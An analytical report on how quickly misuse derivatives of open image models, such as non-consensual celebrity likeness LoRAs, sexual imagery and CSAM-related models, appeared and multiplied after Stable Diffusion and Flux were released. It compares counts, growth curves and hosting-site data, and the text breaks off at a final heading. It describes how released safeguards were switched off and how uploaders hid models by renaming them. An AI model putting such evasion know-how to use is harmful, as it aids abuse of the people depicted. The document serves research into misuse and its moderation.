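# How fast misuse applications multiply after open image model weights are released

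## What do people build on an open image model?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and let people use it through a website. Others publish it, so that anyone can download it, run it on a home computer and change it. The most prominent published model is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022. Black Forest Labs released another, Flux, in August 2024. Hobbyists and businesses have since made tens of thousands of altered versions. Many imitate a painting style or a cartoon character. Some produce sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and how quickly those versions appear after a release matters when developers decide whether to publish another model.

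### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Training starts with pictures and their captions. The software adds random noise to a picture, like the static on an untuned television, and a neural network estimates that noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. The software then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the next estimate comes out a little closer. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion, write the error to be reduced as an average of squared differences, which in slightly simplified notation is

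L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, y)‖² ]

Here ε is the noise the software added, z_t the noisy picture, t the amount of noise, y the caption and θ the weights. Once the error is small, the software can reverse the process. It starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts. After a few dozen steps, it has produced a new picture that fits the user's caption.

Earlier diffusion models ran on every pixel, and training the strongest often took hundreds of GPU-days. Rombach and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers and restore it, then ran the diffusion on the small grid. Shrinking by a factor of eight in each direction, for example, turns 512 by 512 pixels into 64 by 64 positions. They also added attention layers, which let each region of the picture draw on the most relevant words in the prompt. Flux.1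 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also turns noise into an image step by step.

### What a download contains

Everything an open image model has learned is stored in its weights, and publishing them means putting a file online. *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes Stability AI's weights as a single file of "a few gigabytes". In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the model differed from earlier systems because "they released the whole thing".

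Willison was making a comparison with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had opened to users four months earlier without publishing its weights. OpenAI filtered users' prompts and the resulting images, and suspended suspicious accounts. These safeguards ran on OpenAI's machines, between the user and the model. Researchers got some sexual content past the filters, but Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

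Stability AI also took precautions, which included releasing the model under a licence, the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), from CompVis, the university research group that developed the method. The licence grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, alter and redistribute the model, but forbids a list of uses that includes breaking the law, exploiting minors and harassing others. Anyone who passes on an altered version must pass on the same restrictions. The licensor also reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no way to do this when the model is stored on a private disk, and nobody reports to it what images people generate at home. Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable for an open-weight model.

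The other precaution was a safety classifier, a separate program that checks finished pictures and removes unwanted ones. It shipped with the model but was not part of the weights. Stability AI told users they could readily adjust it, and Kamachee and colleagues note that anyone who downloaded the system could also switch it off.

A licence has some force where a third party hosts the model. In 2023 Hugging Face, a general-purpose site for sharing AI models, took down a model that imitated a head of state singing, because the licence of one component ruled out political use. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes the case and treats it as a sign that licences are becoming a moderation tool. But the site can remove only its own copy. Likewise, it can close a user's account for breaking its usage policy, but it cannot delete a file the user has already saved.

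The released weights reflect what the developer put into the training data or left out. Stability AI trained the first Stable Diffusion models on a loosely curated collection of web images that contained a good deal of pornography and, as researchers later found, some child sexual abuse material.

### Three ways to change a model

A base model is the general-purpose model that a developer releases. A derivative is anything someone makes by altering it. Most derivatives come from fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of pictures.

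Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and produces a complete new copy of the model. It suits broad changes, such as shifting the model's output towards photographs or anime. People also merge two derived models by blending their weights, which requires no new training images.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022), from Google Research and Boston University, has a narrower aim, which is to place one particular subject, such as the user's own dog, in scenes where nobody has photographed it. A caption alone cannot do this because even a very detailed description fits many dogs. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on three to five pictures of the subject and tied the subject to a rare word that the user could then put in any caption. To keep the model from turning every dog into this dog, they also trained it on pictures of ordinary dogs that it had generated itself. They tested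 the method on 30 subjects, such as backpacks, stuffed toys and pets. Human raters judged its pictures closer to the subject in 68% of comparisons, against 22% for a rival method that added a new word without changing the network.

The drawback was that each subject, such as a particular dog, needed its own copy of the model. *DiffFit* (2023) points out that for Stable Diffusion this means 859 million parameters per subject. At four bytes per parameter, each copy takes up about 3.4 gigabytes.

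Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, removed most of that bulk. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it at Microsoft for language models. A neural network consists largely of big tables of numbers, and fine-tuning adds a correction to each table. They guessed that the correction is much simpler than the table, so that the product of two thin tables can stand in for it:

W' = W + BA

Training leaves W, the original table, unchanged and adjusts only B and A. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 1,000 columns, each holds 4,000 numbers, so the LoRA file stores 8,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the original million. Multiplying B by A still gives a correction for every entry in W, but each row of corrections must be a mixture of the same four patterns. The 4 is the "rank" in the method's name. Hu and colleagues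 found that very low ranks were enough in their tests. For the language model GPT-3, the file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

LoRA also saves space in image models. In Stable Diffusion, a LoRA usually attaches to the attention layers, where the caption steers the image. An example file in Hugging Face's *LoRA Support in Diffusers* takes up 3 megabytes. *Introducing LoRA*, from the hosting company Replicate, gives about 5 megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for a full model copy made with DreamBooth. Machine Learning Mastery's *Using LoRA in Stable Diffusion* gives a range of 2 to 500 megabytes. Several hundred of the smaller LoRAs fit in the space of one full copy.

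A user loads a LoRA alongside the base model it was trained for, and can adjust its strength or swap it for another in moments. Because each LoRA works only with a particular family of base models, researchers can often count the derivatives of each release.

Most of the files people now trade are LoRAs. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for uses that such sites prohibit or restrict, and 22,806 of the 23,947 they found were LoRAs. On Civitai, the largest site devoted to image models, users can post paid requests for work, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found that most of those requests were for LoRAs. With a LoRA, the buyer can make many pictures rather than receive just one.

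Derivatives scored modestly higher for harmfulness than base models when Wang and colleagues ran 170 of their derivatives, and the 18 base models underneath, on a set of harmful requests. Another AI system scored the pictures from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, and the derivatives averaged 3.42 on the subjects they specialised in. The comparison is rough because the base models' score covers all subjects together. It also doesn't capture the most important difference for abuse, which is that a derivative can reproduce a private individual's face when the base model can't do so reliably.

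### From developer to viewer

Kamachee and colleagues describe the route from a published model to a finished image as a supply chain. A developer publishes a base model on a hosting site, where people upload and download models. Someone downloads it, alters it and uploads the derivative, which others can alter and upload again. An app developer then puts a derivative on a server behind a simple web page, where the customer sees a box for text or a button for uploading a photograph. Someone who sees the picture on social media may not know how it was made. A person with some technical skill can skip most of these steps and work from a downloaded file.

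The hosting site Civitai went online in late 2022. Gorwa and Veale attribute much of its appeal to an easy-to-use web page that showed large sample pictures next to each model, whereas users complained that Hugging Face did not show what a model produced. Civitai also let people generate images without downloading anything, which made it a hosted tool. Archive sites list or store copies of models from other sites, including models that those sites have removed.

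Gorwa and Veale argue that this trade is hard to police because a model is both content and a tool. A moderator can judge an uploaded picture by looking at it, but an uploaded model can produce any number of pictures, most of them later and on someone else's machine. They also point out that Civitai hosted pornographic models alongside models of real people, and that a user could combine the two to make images the site forbade.

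Wang and colleagues traced derivatives from their collection into 1,102 software projects on GitHub, and found two companies selling online access to 3,930 of the derivatives. Other uses are harder to trace, because outsiders often cannot tell which model a paid app runs, and the operator may have reasons to mislead them. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives two such reasons. An operator whose LoRA breaches the base model's licence may claim to own the whole model, and one whose LoRA produces illicit pictures may blame the base model. Counts of files on hosting sites are therefore weak evidence of which models apps use.

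### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means making or sharing sexual images of a real person without their consent (non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII), making child sexual abuse material (CSAM), or copying a real person's likeness without permission, even in images that are not openly sexual. A likeness model is a derivative trained to depict one identifiable person. It is not misuse if that person is the model's maker or a consenting actor, but there is rarely evidence of consent. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found no mention of consent in any of the likeness-model descriptions they examined.

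A misuse derivative is one that its maker built or advertised for a purpose that hosting sites prohibit or restrict. A misuse application is anything that uses a base model for such a purpose, whether a derivative, a paid app or a hosted tool.

Wang and colleagues compared the written rules of seven of the sites. All seven prohibit or restrict likenesses of real people, but only three restrict pictures that are merely sexualised in pose or angle. Pornography is lawful in some countries and forbidden in others, and much of it depicts no real person. A model that draws invented adults is therefore not misuse for that reason alone, even if it is labelled NSFW ("not safe for work", for sexual or graphic content). The same is true of a model for fan art or a painter's style, although either may lead to a copyright dispute.

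The distinction greatly changes the numbers. Wang and colleagues' total of 23,947 models covers anything that at least one site restricts, including copyright infringement. They labeled only 935 of those models as real-person likeness and 1,105 as minors in sexual contexts, which is under 9% of the total even if no model carried both labels.

Much of the remaining traffic is ordinary use. Hawkins and colleagues used names and descriptions to judge whether each of 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Hugging Face and Civitai was for sexual content or for the likeness of a real person. On Civitai, likeness models made up 8.5% of downloads of Stable Diffusion derivatives and sexual models 3.4%, leaving at least 88% for everything else. For Flux, the shares were 21% and 12%, leaving about two thirds.

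These figures probably make the sites look better than they are, since a maker who expects removal has reason to choose a harmless name. Gorwa and Veale, drawing on press investigations and users' own tallies, conclude that people looking for pornography account for a substantial proportion of Civitai's traffic. The figures and this conclusion can both be right, because users can make pornography with a model whose name and description never mention it, and much of that pornography depicts no real person.

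## Where do the counts come from?

No one keeps a register of what people build on Stable Diffusion or Flux, so researchers count derivatives with a program that downloads a hosting site's record of each model. A record usually holds the model's name, uploader, date, description, download total and tags, which are short labels such as "anime" or "woman". The saved records show the site as it was on the day of collection. The researchers then use the records to decide which models are misuse derivatives, and they rarely run a model to check. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images because they did not want to add to the harm they were measuring.

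Published totals for likeness models range from 935 to at least 50,000. They differ mostly because researchers searched different places on different dates and relied on different words in the records.

### Snapshots of Civitai

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected Civitai's records up to 15 December 2023 for *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*. The records covered 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images that users had made with those models and posted.

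They identified likeness models in two ways. First, they had ChatGPT sort the 500 most common tags into themes, corrected the sorting by hand, and counted every model with a tag in the theme "Deepfakes", which gave 20,490 models. But that theme included tags such as "model" and "realism", which fit pictures of invented people just as well. Second, they counted the models that a field in Civitai's own records marks as depicting a real person, which gave 13,516. The first total is about 50% larger, though both come from the same records on the same day. For images, the tag count was about six times as large, at 900,796 against 149,227 made with a model that the site had marked. The tag totals are a poor measure of how many models and images depict real people, and the field is the better guide.

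Hawkins and colleagues relied on a single tag, "Celebrity", which uploaders choose themselves. Nearly all the models in an initial batch they checked were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, so they treated the tag as a marker of likeness models. By the end of December 2024, Civitai had 34,439 such models.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) provides a good independent check on that number. It uses a separate snapshot of Civitai, taken on 19 January 2025, with 231,252 models and 40,630,560 images. Instead of the "Celebrity" tag, it relies on the site's real-person field, which marked 33,804 add-on models. The two totals differ by less than 2%. It seems safe to say that Civitai then held roughly 34,000 models openly marked as depicting real people, though neither method counts likeness models that nobody had marked.

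The number of models also differs from the number of people they depict. Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and used three language models to identify each person. They kept a case only if at least two of the three gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender, and then merged the models of the same person. This left 8,243 people. The number fell partly because several models can depict one person and partly because uncertain cases were discarded. Private individuals are mostly excluded at this step, because a language model can only recognise someone with a public record.

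Any snapshot also leaves out models that the site or the uploader had already deleted. Early uploads have had more time to be deleted, so a monthly chart of uploads from one snapshot will tend to undercount the early months and make growth look steeper than it was.

### Samples by name and by keyword

The "Celebrity" count covers one site and does not distinguish between base models. To separate them, Hawkins and colleagues drew a smaller sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, taking models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. They dropped the developers' own releases and compressed copies of them, along with any model with fewer than 250 total downloads on Civitai or fewer than 10 a month on Hugging Face. On Civitai they kept only LoRAs. That left 15,349 models, 10,991 for Stable Diffusion and 4,358 for Flux.

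They then labelled each model by hand. If a title contained a name, they searched Google to see whether it belonged to an identifiable person, and they removed models that only drew cartoons. They labelled a model as sexual if its title contained any of seven words or if it was a likeness model of an adult performer. They report no error rate for these labels. They also found 716 models that seemed to be on both sites, and kept both copies to compare the sites.

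These filters removed most of the likeness models. The sample contains 1,884 from Civitai, while searching by tag had found 34,439 on the same site at the same time. Someone who uploads a model of an actress has little reason to put "SD" in its title, and many such models never reach 250 downloads. The sample is therefore much better for comparing shares than for estimating totals. Even the shares are not fully comparable, because a Flux derivative had had at most five months to reach 250 downloads, while some Stable Diffusion derivatives had had two years, so the Flux sample leans towards models that became popular quickly.

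Wang and colleagues searched more widely, covering eight sites and every kind of prohibited or restricted use. They took 99 keywords from the sites' written rules, about ten for each of ten categories, and entered them in the sites' own search engines. This returned 42,906 candidates that were either full models or LoRAs. They used GPT-5, a language model that can also read images, to classify the records. It labeled 28,948 as text-to-image models and, in a second pass, labeled 23,947 of those as advertised for at least one restricted use. The snapshot dates from 31 May 2026.

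This is the only count with a full set of accuracy checks. Two people labelled 500 random candidates at each stage. In the first stage, GPT-5 wrongly accepted none and missed about 10% of the real text-to-image models. In the second stage, about 12% of its misuse labels were wrong, and it missed about 6% of the misuse labels that the people gave. Some of its mistakes were misreadings, such as mistaking a warning against political manipulation for an offer of it. The errors nearly cancel, so correcting the total for them gives about 25,000.

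But all these rates cover only models that the search engines returned. Wang and colleagues did not measure how many misuse derivatives the keywords missed, so they call their total a lower bound.

The second stage matters because a raw keyword total could easily be far too high. In a cruder search, Kamachee and colleagues entered seven suggestive terms on Civitai and Hugging Face and found more than 29,000 image and video models. They caution that a matching term does not confirm a model's purpose, and one of the seven was "realistic". Wang and colleagues discarded 44% of their candidates after reading the records.

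### What the records leave out

All of these methods depend on what the uploader chose to write. In *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, 404 Media reports that after Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would ban likeness models, users copied models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", so nobody could find them there by searching for the person. A separate archive site identified the files for visitors. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the copies, and only because Wagner and Cetinic had kept a list of the deleted models with a digital fingerprint of each file, which stays the same when the file is renamed.

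Uploaders also use milder disguises. Wang and colleagues found 66 models whose names spelled sensitive words with altered letters or symbols. Some uploaders leave out explicit tags. Of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, Hawkins and colleagues found only 46 tagged "nsfw" and 77 tagged "nude", yet 2,975 had a tag identifying the person as a porn performer. Civitai's rules forbade explicit pictures of real people, so a plain label could get a model removed.

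Training software often writes notes into a LoRA file, which could help a researcher check the file's description. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, examined these notes in 63,288 LoRAs from one large, unnamed hosting site. About 21% came from a program that records the training in detail, including the image set and how often each caption word appeared. Another 45% came from a program that records little more than the base model, the length of training and a single trigger word, the word a user types to call up the model's subject. The rest varied. For most of these LoRAs, then, a researcher has little evidence to expose a false description.

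Africa and colleagues propose a way to screen for misuse derivatives without using their descriptions, but did not count them. For each LoRA, they calculate the direction in which its correction to the base model pushes the network's output most strongly. LoRAs trained on similar subjects should push in similar directions, so a simple classifier can learn to sort them without generating any images.

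The researchers could not lawfully train abusive models to test the classifier, so they used harmless ones. On 300 LoRAs of synthetic faces, it separated children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they hid the age behind a trigger word, the score fell to 0.83. The classifier has to be retrained for each base model, and its performance on real abusive LoRAs is unknown. If it works on them, a site could use it to count models that uploaders have falsely described, which none of the existing counts can include.

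### 34,439 or 935?

The counts of likeness models look like this when set side by side:

| Date of data | Source | How the models were identified | Likeness models |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Wei and colleagues | Tags sorted into a theme, Civitai | 20,490 |
| December 2023 | Wei and colleagues | Civitai's real-person field | 13,516 |
| December 2024 | Hawkins and colleagues | "Celebrity" tag, Civitai | 34,439 |
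| December 2024 | Hawkins and colleagues | Base model in the name, then hand labels, Civitai | 1,884 |
| January 2025 | Wagner and Cetinic | Civitai's real-person field, add-on models | 33,804 |
| After May 2025 | 404 Media, from Wagner and Cetinic's data | Models deleted from Civitai | at least 50,000 |
| May 2026 | Wang and colleagues | Keywords and GPT-5, eight sites | 935 |

The last count covers eight sites and comes 17 months after the "Celebrity" count, yet it is 37 times smaller. A different definition, the deletions, and the search method could explain the difference.

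Differences in definition probably explain the least of the gap between the two teams' counts. Both teams were looking for models of identifiable real people. Wang and colleagues included people who are not celebrities and counted each version of a model separately, which should have raised their number. They also kept only the labels in which GPT-5 had the highest confidence and left out file types other than full models and LoRAs, which should have lowered it. The table gives some idea of how much a definition can matter. The two December 2023 totals differ by a factor of 1.5, and the counts from the "Celebrity" tag and the real-person field differ by 2%. Even a factor of 1.5 would only reduce 34,439 to about 23,000.

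Deletion explains much more. Civitai removed at least 50,000 likeness models after the 2025 ban. That is roughly consistent with the 34,439 counted in December 2024, because uploaders added nearly 2,400 that month, and five more months at the same pace would have brought the total to about 46,000. A year after the ban, a search of Civitai could find only models that the site had missed or that people had uploaded since. The copies that 404 Media traced on Hugging Face amount to about a tenth of the deleted models. If no others survived, deletion cut the supply from 50,000 to 5,000.

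That still leaves a gap, because 935 is less than a fifth of 5,000. The search method helps explain it. Wang and colleagues searched Hugging Face, but a keyword search does not find a file named "Test model", and GPT-5 has nothing to judge if the description is blank. Their example keywords, such as "NSFW" and "weapon", name a kind of content, whereas a likeness model is usually named after a person. The models GPT-5 missed also mainly depicted real people and copyrighted characters, especially where the uploader had used an alias or an uncommon name. The researchers also searched an archive site and found 997 models that Civitai had removed. These cover every kind of misuse, so they can include at most 2% of the deleted likeness models.

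Roughly, the number of likeness models on Civitai grew by about 45% between the end of 2024 and the ban, deletion left perhaps a tenth of them available, and the keyword search and GPT-5 together found less than a fifth of that tenth. It is uncertain how much of the reduction came from deletion and how much from the search. If more copies survived than 404 Media found, deletion explains less and the search more. If Hugging Face had removed the copies before May 2026, deletion explains more and the search less. A search method alone can have a very large effect, since the name filter of Hawkins and colleagues missed about 17 of every 18 likeness models on a site where nothing had yet been banned.

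So I would not read the two figures as a 97% fall in the number of likeness models. The first is a good estimate of what Civitai openly offered at the end of 2024, while the second is the number an outsider could still find by keyword in 2026, after the largest supplier had removed its likeness models.

### Models, downloads and images

Even a perfect count of the models on hosting sites would be a lower bound on the number people have made. Anyone can train a LoRA at home and keep it or share it only in a private group, and no study can estimate how many people do. Hawkins and colleagues add that people who make the worst material, including CSAM, usually share it in more restricted places than Civitai.

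Copies, by contrast, can inflate the count. Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model and each copy on another site as a separate model, and 9,760 of their 23,947 entries were copies that one site had taken from another. Before versions are merged, the collection holds between about 14,000 distinct models, if it includes every original, and about 24,000, if it includes none. The total is best read as the number of files on offer, with some models counted more than once.

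Download counts are a poor measure of use. One person may download a model and never open it, another may make thousands of pictures with it, and people who used Civitai's generator downloaded nothing. Download totals also cannot be added across sites, because sites count over different periods. Hawkins and colleagues had monthly figures from Hugging Face but lifetime figures from Civitai. In Wang and colleagues' collection, entries on one archive site showed an average of 23,023 downloads, against 1,549 on Civitai, although every entry on the archive site came from elsewhere.

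Civitai records which model made a posted image, so Wei and colleagues could compare a model's downloads with at least some of the images made with it. Among likeness models, the correlation between downloads and posted images was 0.34, so downloads account for about 12% of the variation in posted images. The median likeness model had 7 posted images, compared with a median of 16 for other models.

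The figures cover only pictures that users chose to post on Civitai, and the rules gave users a reason not to post explicit pictures of real people there, so the figures don't show that people use likeness models less. Model labels are also a poor basis for estimating the number of sexual images. Wei and colleagues found that 88% of the images Civitai classed as NSFW came from models that it had not marked NSFW.

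## How fast did misuse applications appear and multiply?

People were making sexual pictures of celebrities with Stable Diffusion before Stability AI officially released it. Other kinds of misuse followed over the next year or so, and most needed a training method, a website or an easy interface first. After that, the number of likeness models grew quickly, though no faster than the rest of Civitai.

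### The first fourteen months

Before 2022, making a convincing fake nude of a real person required either skill and time with a program such as Photoshop or one of the early AI "nudification" tools that spread from 2017. Kamachee and colleagues describe the results of those tools as inflexible and uneven in realism. Text-to-image software could not yet consistently produce realistic photographs.

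Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to researchers, and the weights reportedly leaked. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, users of the anonymous message board 4chan were making pornographic pictures of celebrities with the leaked copy by 17 August 2022. The entry relies on one TechCrunch article published after the official release, so the order of events is more certain than the exact day.

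Stable Diffusion's official release was on 22 August, as Willison noted in a blog post a week later. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation* (2022), an automatic summary of press coverage, is dated 24 August. It lists fake celebrity nudes among the harms and records that Reddit had banned several forums for sharing them.

In these first days the victims were mostly famous, since a base model learns famous faces from its training pictures. Private people were also at some risk, because the model could alter an existing photograph. In The Decoder's *Undressed by a prompt*, the artist Denis Shiryaev turned a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude and said the software was much easier to use than DeepNude, an older tool built for that purpose.

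A model had to be fine-tuned before it could draw a private person in any scene. Kamachee and colleagues say DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method, was released in September 2022. The earliest misuse derivatives that Wang and colleagues found appeared on Hugging Face in October. Of their three examples, two imitate commercial cartoon characters, one makes fetish pictures, and none depicts a real person.

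Civitai opened in November 2022, and Hawkins and colleagues found that the first model with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag dates from the same month. Groups devoted to sexual images had also formed by then. Gupta (2022) discussed the ethics of one such community in *Unstable Diffusion* on 14 November.

Paid services are harder to date, because reporters usually find them after they have been running for some time. Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (November 2023) describes a paid image generator whose customers made sexual pictures of people they knew. On 26 August, one customer told other users about making nudes of a wife's friend. The company said its main customers were online performers who wanted pictures of themselves.

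The analysis firm Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, counted more than 24 million visitors in September 2023 to the websites of 34 providers of synthetic intimate images. Some of these providers may have used older software.

Civitai itself became a marketplace around this time. In 2023, 404 Media's *Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale* described thousands of pornographic models on the site, trained on pictures of real people without their consent. The earliest paid request in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* dates from 15 October 2023.

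| Date | Lag after 22 August 2022 | Event | What it needed besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August 2022 | 5 days before | Sexual images of celebrities, from leaked weights | Nothing |
| 24 August 2022 | 2 days | Press reports of fake celebrity nudes | Nothing |
| October 2022 | 6 to 10 weeks | First misuse derivatives on Hugging Face | A fine-tuning method |
| By 14 November 2022 | At most 12 weeks | A named community for sexual images | People who shared the interest |
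| November 2022 | 10 to 14 weeks | First "Celebrity" model on Civitai | A fine-tuning method and a hosting site |
| By 26 August 2023 | At most a year | A paid service used against a private person | A web interface and a way to take payment |
| October 2023 | 14 months | Paid requests on Civitai | A payment system on the site |

Most of these lags are upper limits. Someone may have uploaded a likeness model in September 2022 and deleted it before any researcher looked.

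### What the delays were for

Hugging Face was already open when the weights came out, and its staff had helped Stability AI prepare the release, so a lack of places to publish can't explain why the first misuse derivatives took at least six weeks to appear. DreamBooth's arrival in September and the time people needed to learn it are a better explanation.

Civitai's first "Celebrity" model appeared in the month the site opened, when the method was about two months old. The lag of 10 to 14 weeks mostly reflects how long it took someone to build Civitai. If the site had existed in August, the first such model would probably have appeared in September or October.

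Interfaces became easier to use in stages. According to Wagner and Cetinic, free programs from 2022 and 2023 let people without technical skill personalise models by replacing typed commands with buttons. Customers of a paid website needed even less skill because they didn't have to install anything, and they didn't need their own graphics card.

If this reading is right, the delays should shrink for later releases, because the methods, sites and programs remain in place. Flux is the best available test. Hawkins and colleagues found that the number of new likeness models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux was released. If Flux caused the jump, the delay fell from about three months to a few weeks at most. Kamachee and colleagues see the beginning of a similar sequence in open video models.

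The three months that Stable Diffusion needed are a poor guide to the typical lag for an open image model, because people had to invent many of the tools during that time and have not had to invent them again.

### 34,439 likeness models in 26 months

Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 "Celebrity" models uploaded over 26 months, an average of about 1,325 a month. Almost 2,400 were uploaded in December 2024, 1.8 times that average, so the pace had risen.

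People had downloaded these models 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 downloads per model. These are lifetime totals, so they can't show whether demand grew as fast as supply.

Forecasts depend on whether uploads rose by a steady amount each month or by a steady percentage, because a steady percentage is exponential growth and soon produces much larger numbers. Hawkins and colleagues published the monthly figures only as a chart, but the total and the last month's count are enough to rule out some growth curves. If uploads had doubled every three months, December 2024 alone would have brought about 7,100 new models, three times the actual number.

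A slower exponential curve and a straight line both fit the total of 34,439 uploads and the last month's 2,400. Monthly uploads could have started at about 620 in November 2022 and grown by 5.5% a month, doubling roughly every 13 months, or started at about 250 and risen by 86 a month.

Wei and colleagues' snapshot of Civitai from 15 December 2023, about halfway through the period, had 13,516 models marked in the site's real-person field. Wagner and Cetinic's snapshot from 19 January 2025 had 33,804. The field agrees closely with the "Celebrity" tag.

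| Pattern of uploads | First month | Last month | Predicted total by 15 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number every month | 1,325 | 1,325 | 17,900 |
| 86 more each month | 250 | 2,400 | 10,600 |
| 5.5% more each month | 620 | 2,400 | 12,100 |
| Actual count | Not published | Almost 2,400 | 13,516 |

Both rising curves predict too few models by December 2023. The exponential one comes closer, and deletions could account for the difference, since the earlier count includes models later removed. But it implausibly implies 620 likeness models in the month Civitai opened, when users posted only 3,451 images on the whole site.

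A third pattern, in which uploads sped up during 2024, fits better. Subtracting the two counts gives 20,288 likeness models added between 15 December 2023 and 19 January 2025. If uploads from August 2024 onwards ran at the December 2024 rate of 2,400 a month, they would account for about 13,500 of the additions. That leaves 6,800 for the seven and a half months before August, or roughly 900 a month. If the five months from August averaged only 2,000, the earlier rate would be about 1,200 a month.

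Uploads averaged about 1,040 a month in the site's first 13 months, even though the site started from nothing. They therefore probably climbed during 2023, levelled off until the summer of 2024 and then rose sharply. Deletions make this pattern slightly uncertain. If a tenth of the December 2023 models had disappeared by January 2025, the rate before August 2024 would be about 180 a month higher, but it would still rise sharply afterwards.

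This reconstruction is based on a few totals and on Hawkins and colleagues' description of their chart. Still, it suggests that extending a single smooth curve fitted to the whole period would forecast poorly. The step in August 2024 accounts for much of the growth, and whether a similar step would happen again depends on what caused it.

The series can't be extended on the same basis, because Civitai's 2025 ban covered every model in it. Wang and colleagues have monthly figures up to May 2026, but these cover all misuse derivatives that a keyword search could still find. Their highest peak, in April 2025, is misleading as a sign of growth because nearly half of that month's entries date from a single day, when an archive site took in copies from Civitai. New misuse derivatives on Civitai itself stayed level, at 451 in April and 446 in May.

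### The rest of Civitai grew just as fast

A rising number of likeness models could mean that people were turning to misuse, or just that Civitai was getting bigger. The two snapshots allow a direct comparison:

| | 15 December 2023 | 19 January 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 87,042 | 231,252 | 2.7 times |
| Marked as depicting a real person | 13,516 | 33,804 | 2.5 times |
| Share of all models | 15.5% | 14.6% | |

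The number of likeness models grew slightly more slowly than the number of other models. The later figure leaves out any likeness models that were full models rather than add-ons, but including them couldn't change the result much, because only 4% of the site's models in January 2025 were full models.

The share of new models that depicted a real person was stable at about one in seven over these 13 months. Multiplying that share by the number of derivatives expected on a hosting site with Civitai's rules of that time would therefore give a reasonable first guess at the number of likeness models, though the average can hide large differences between base models.

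The number of images grew much faster than the number of models. In Wagner and Cetinic's data, users posted 661,746 images in December 2023 and 5,539,773 in December 2024, more than eight times as many. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of how much people use them.

It is also a poor measure of how many people train models. Kamachee and colleagues cite Civitai's report that users trained 446,000 LoRAs with its tools in 2024. The site's total number of models of all kinds grew by about 144,000 over a slightly longer period. Even if all the new models had been trained with Civitai's tools, users would have published fewer than a third of what they trained there. Many of the others were presumably failed attempts, but some were finished models that their makers kept private.

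### Sexual images on Civitai

Wagner and Cetinic report that the share of NSFW images on Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Their monthly figures show that the rise was uneven:

| Month | Images posted | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 3,451 | 12% |
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
| February 2023 | 65,916 | 51% |
| July 2023 | 324,691 | 50% |
| December 2023 | 661,746 | 56% |
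| April 2024 | 1,854,660 | 73% |
| July 2024 | 3,518,577 | 81% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

The share reached half within three months of the site's launch and stayed near there until the autumn of 2023. It then rose to 81% by July 2024 and stopped rising. Nearly all of this later increase came before the release of Flux in August 2024, when the share dipped to 79%.

The number of images grew faster than the percentages suggest. Monthly NSFW images rose about 400-fold between January 2023 and December 2024, and other images about 72-fold. Monthly postings more than doubled between January and April 2024, but growth then slowed to a nearly steady increase of about 460,000 a month.

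In these figures, "NSFW" covers every rating above PG, the site's mildest. That includes PG-13, which covers revealing clothes and light gore. Civitai assigns ratings partly with automatic classifiers, and Wagner and Cetinic warn that such classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. An NSFW share of 80% therefore does not mean that 80% of the images were pornographic, and most of them may not have depicted real people.

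Data on paid requests support the general direction of Wagner and Cetinic's trend but don't show the same levelling off. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* used Civitai's ratings with a stricter NSFW threshold that excluded PG-13, and also counted requests whose text asked for sexual material. By September 2024, more than half of each week's requests were NSFW, and the share kept rising.

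Of 4,847 requests up to January 2025, the researchers identified 323 for the likeness of a real person. Only 24 of those were openly sexual, which the site's rules forbade.

The trend in sexual images therefore seems largely separate from the growth in likeness models. Between December 2023 and December 2024, the NSFW share of images rose by about 24 percentage points while the share of models depicting real people barely changed, so either trend would have been a poor predictor of the other.

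### Did Flux cause the jump of August 2024?

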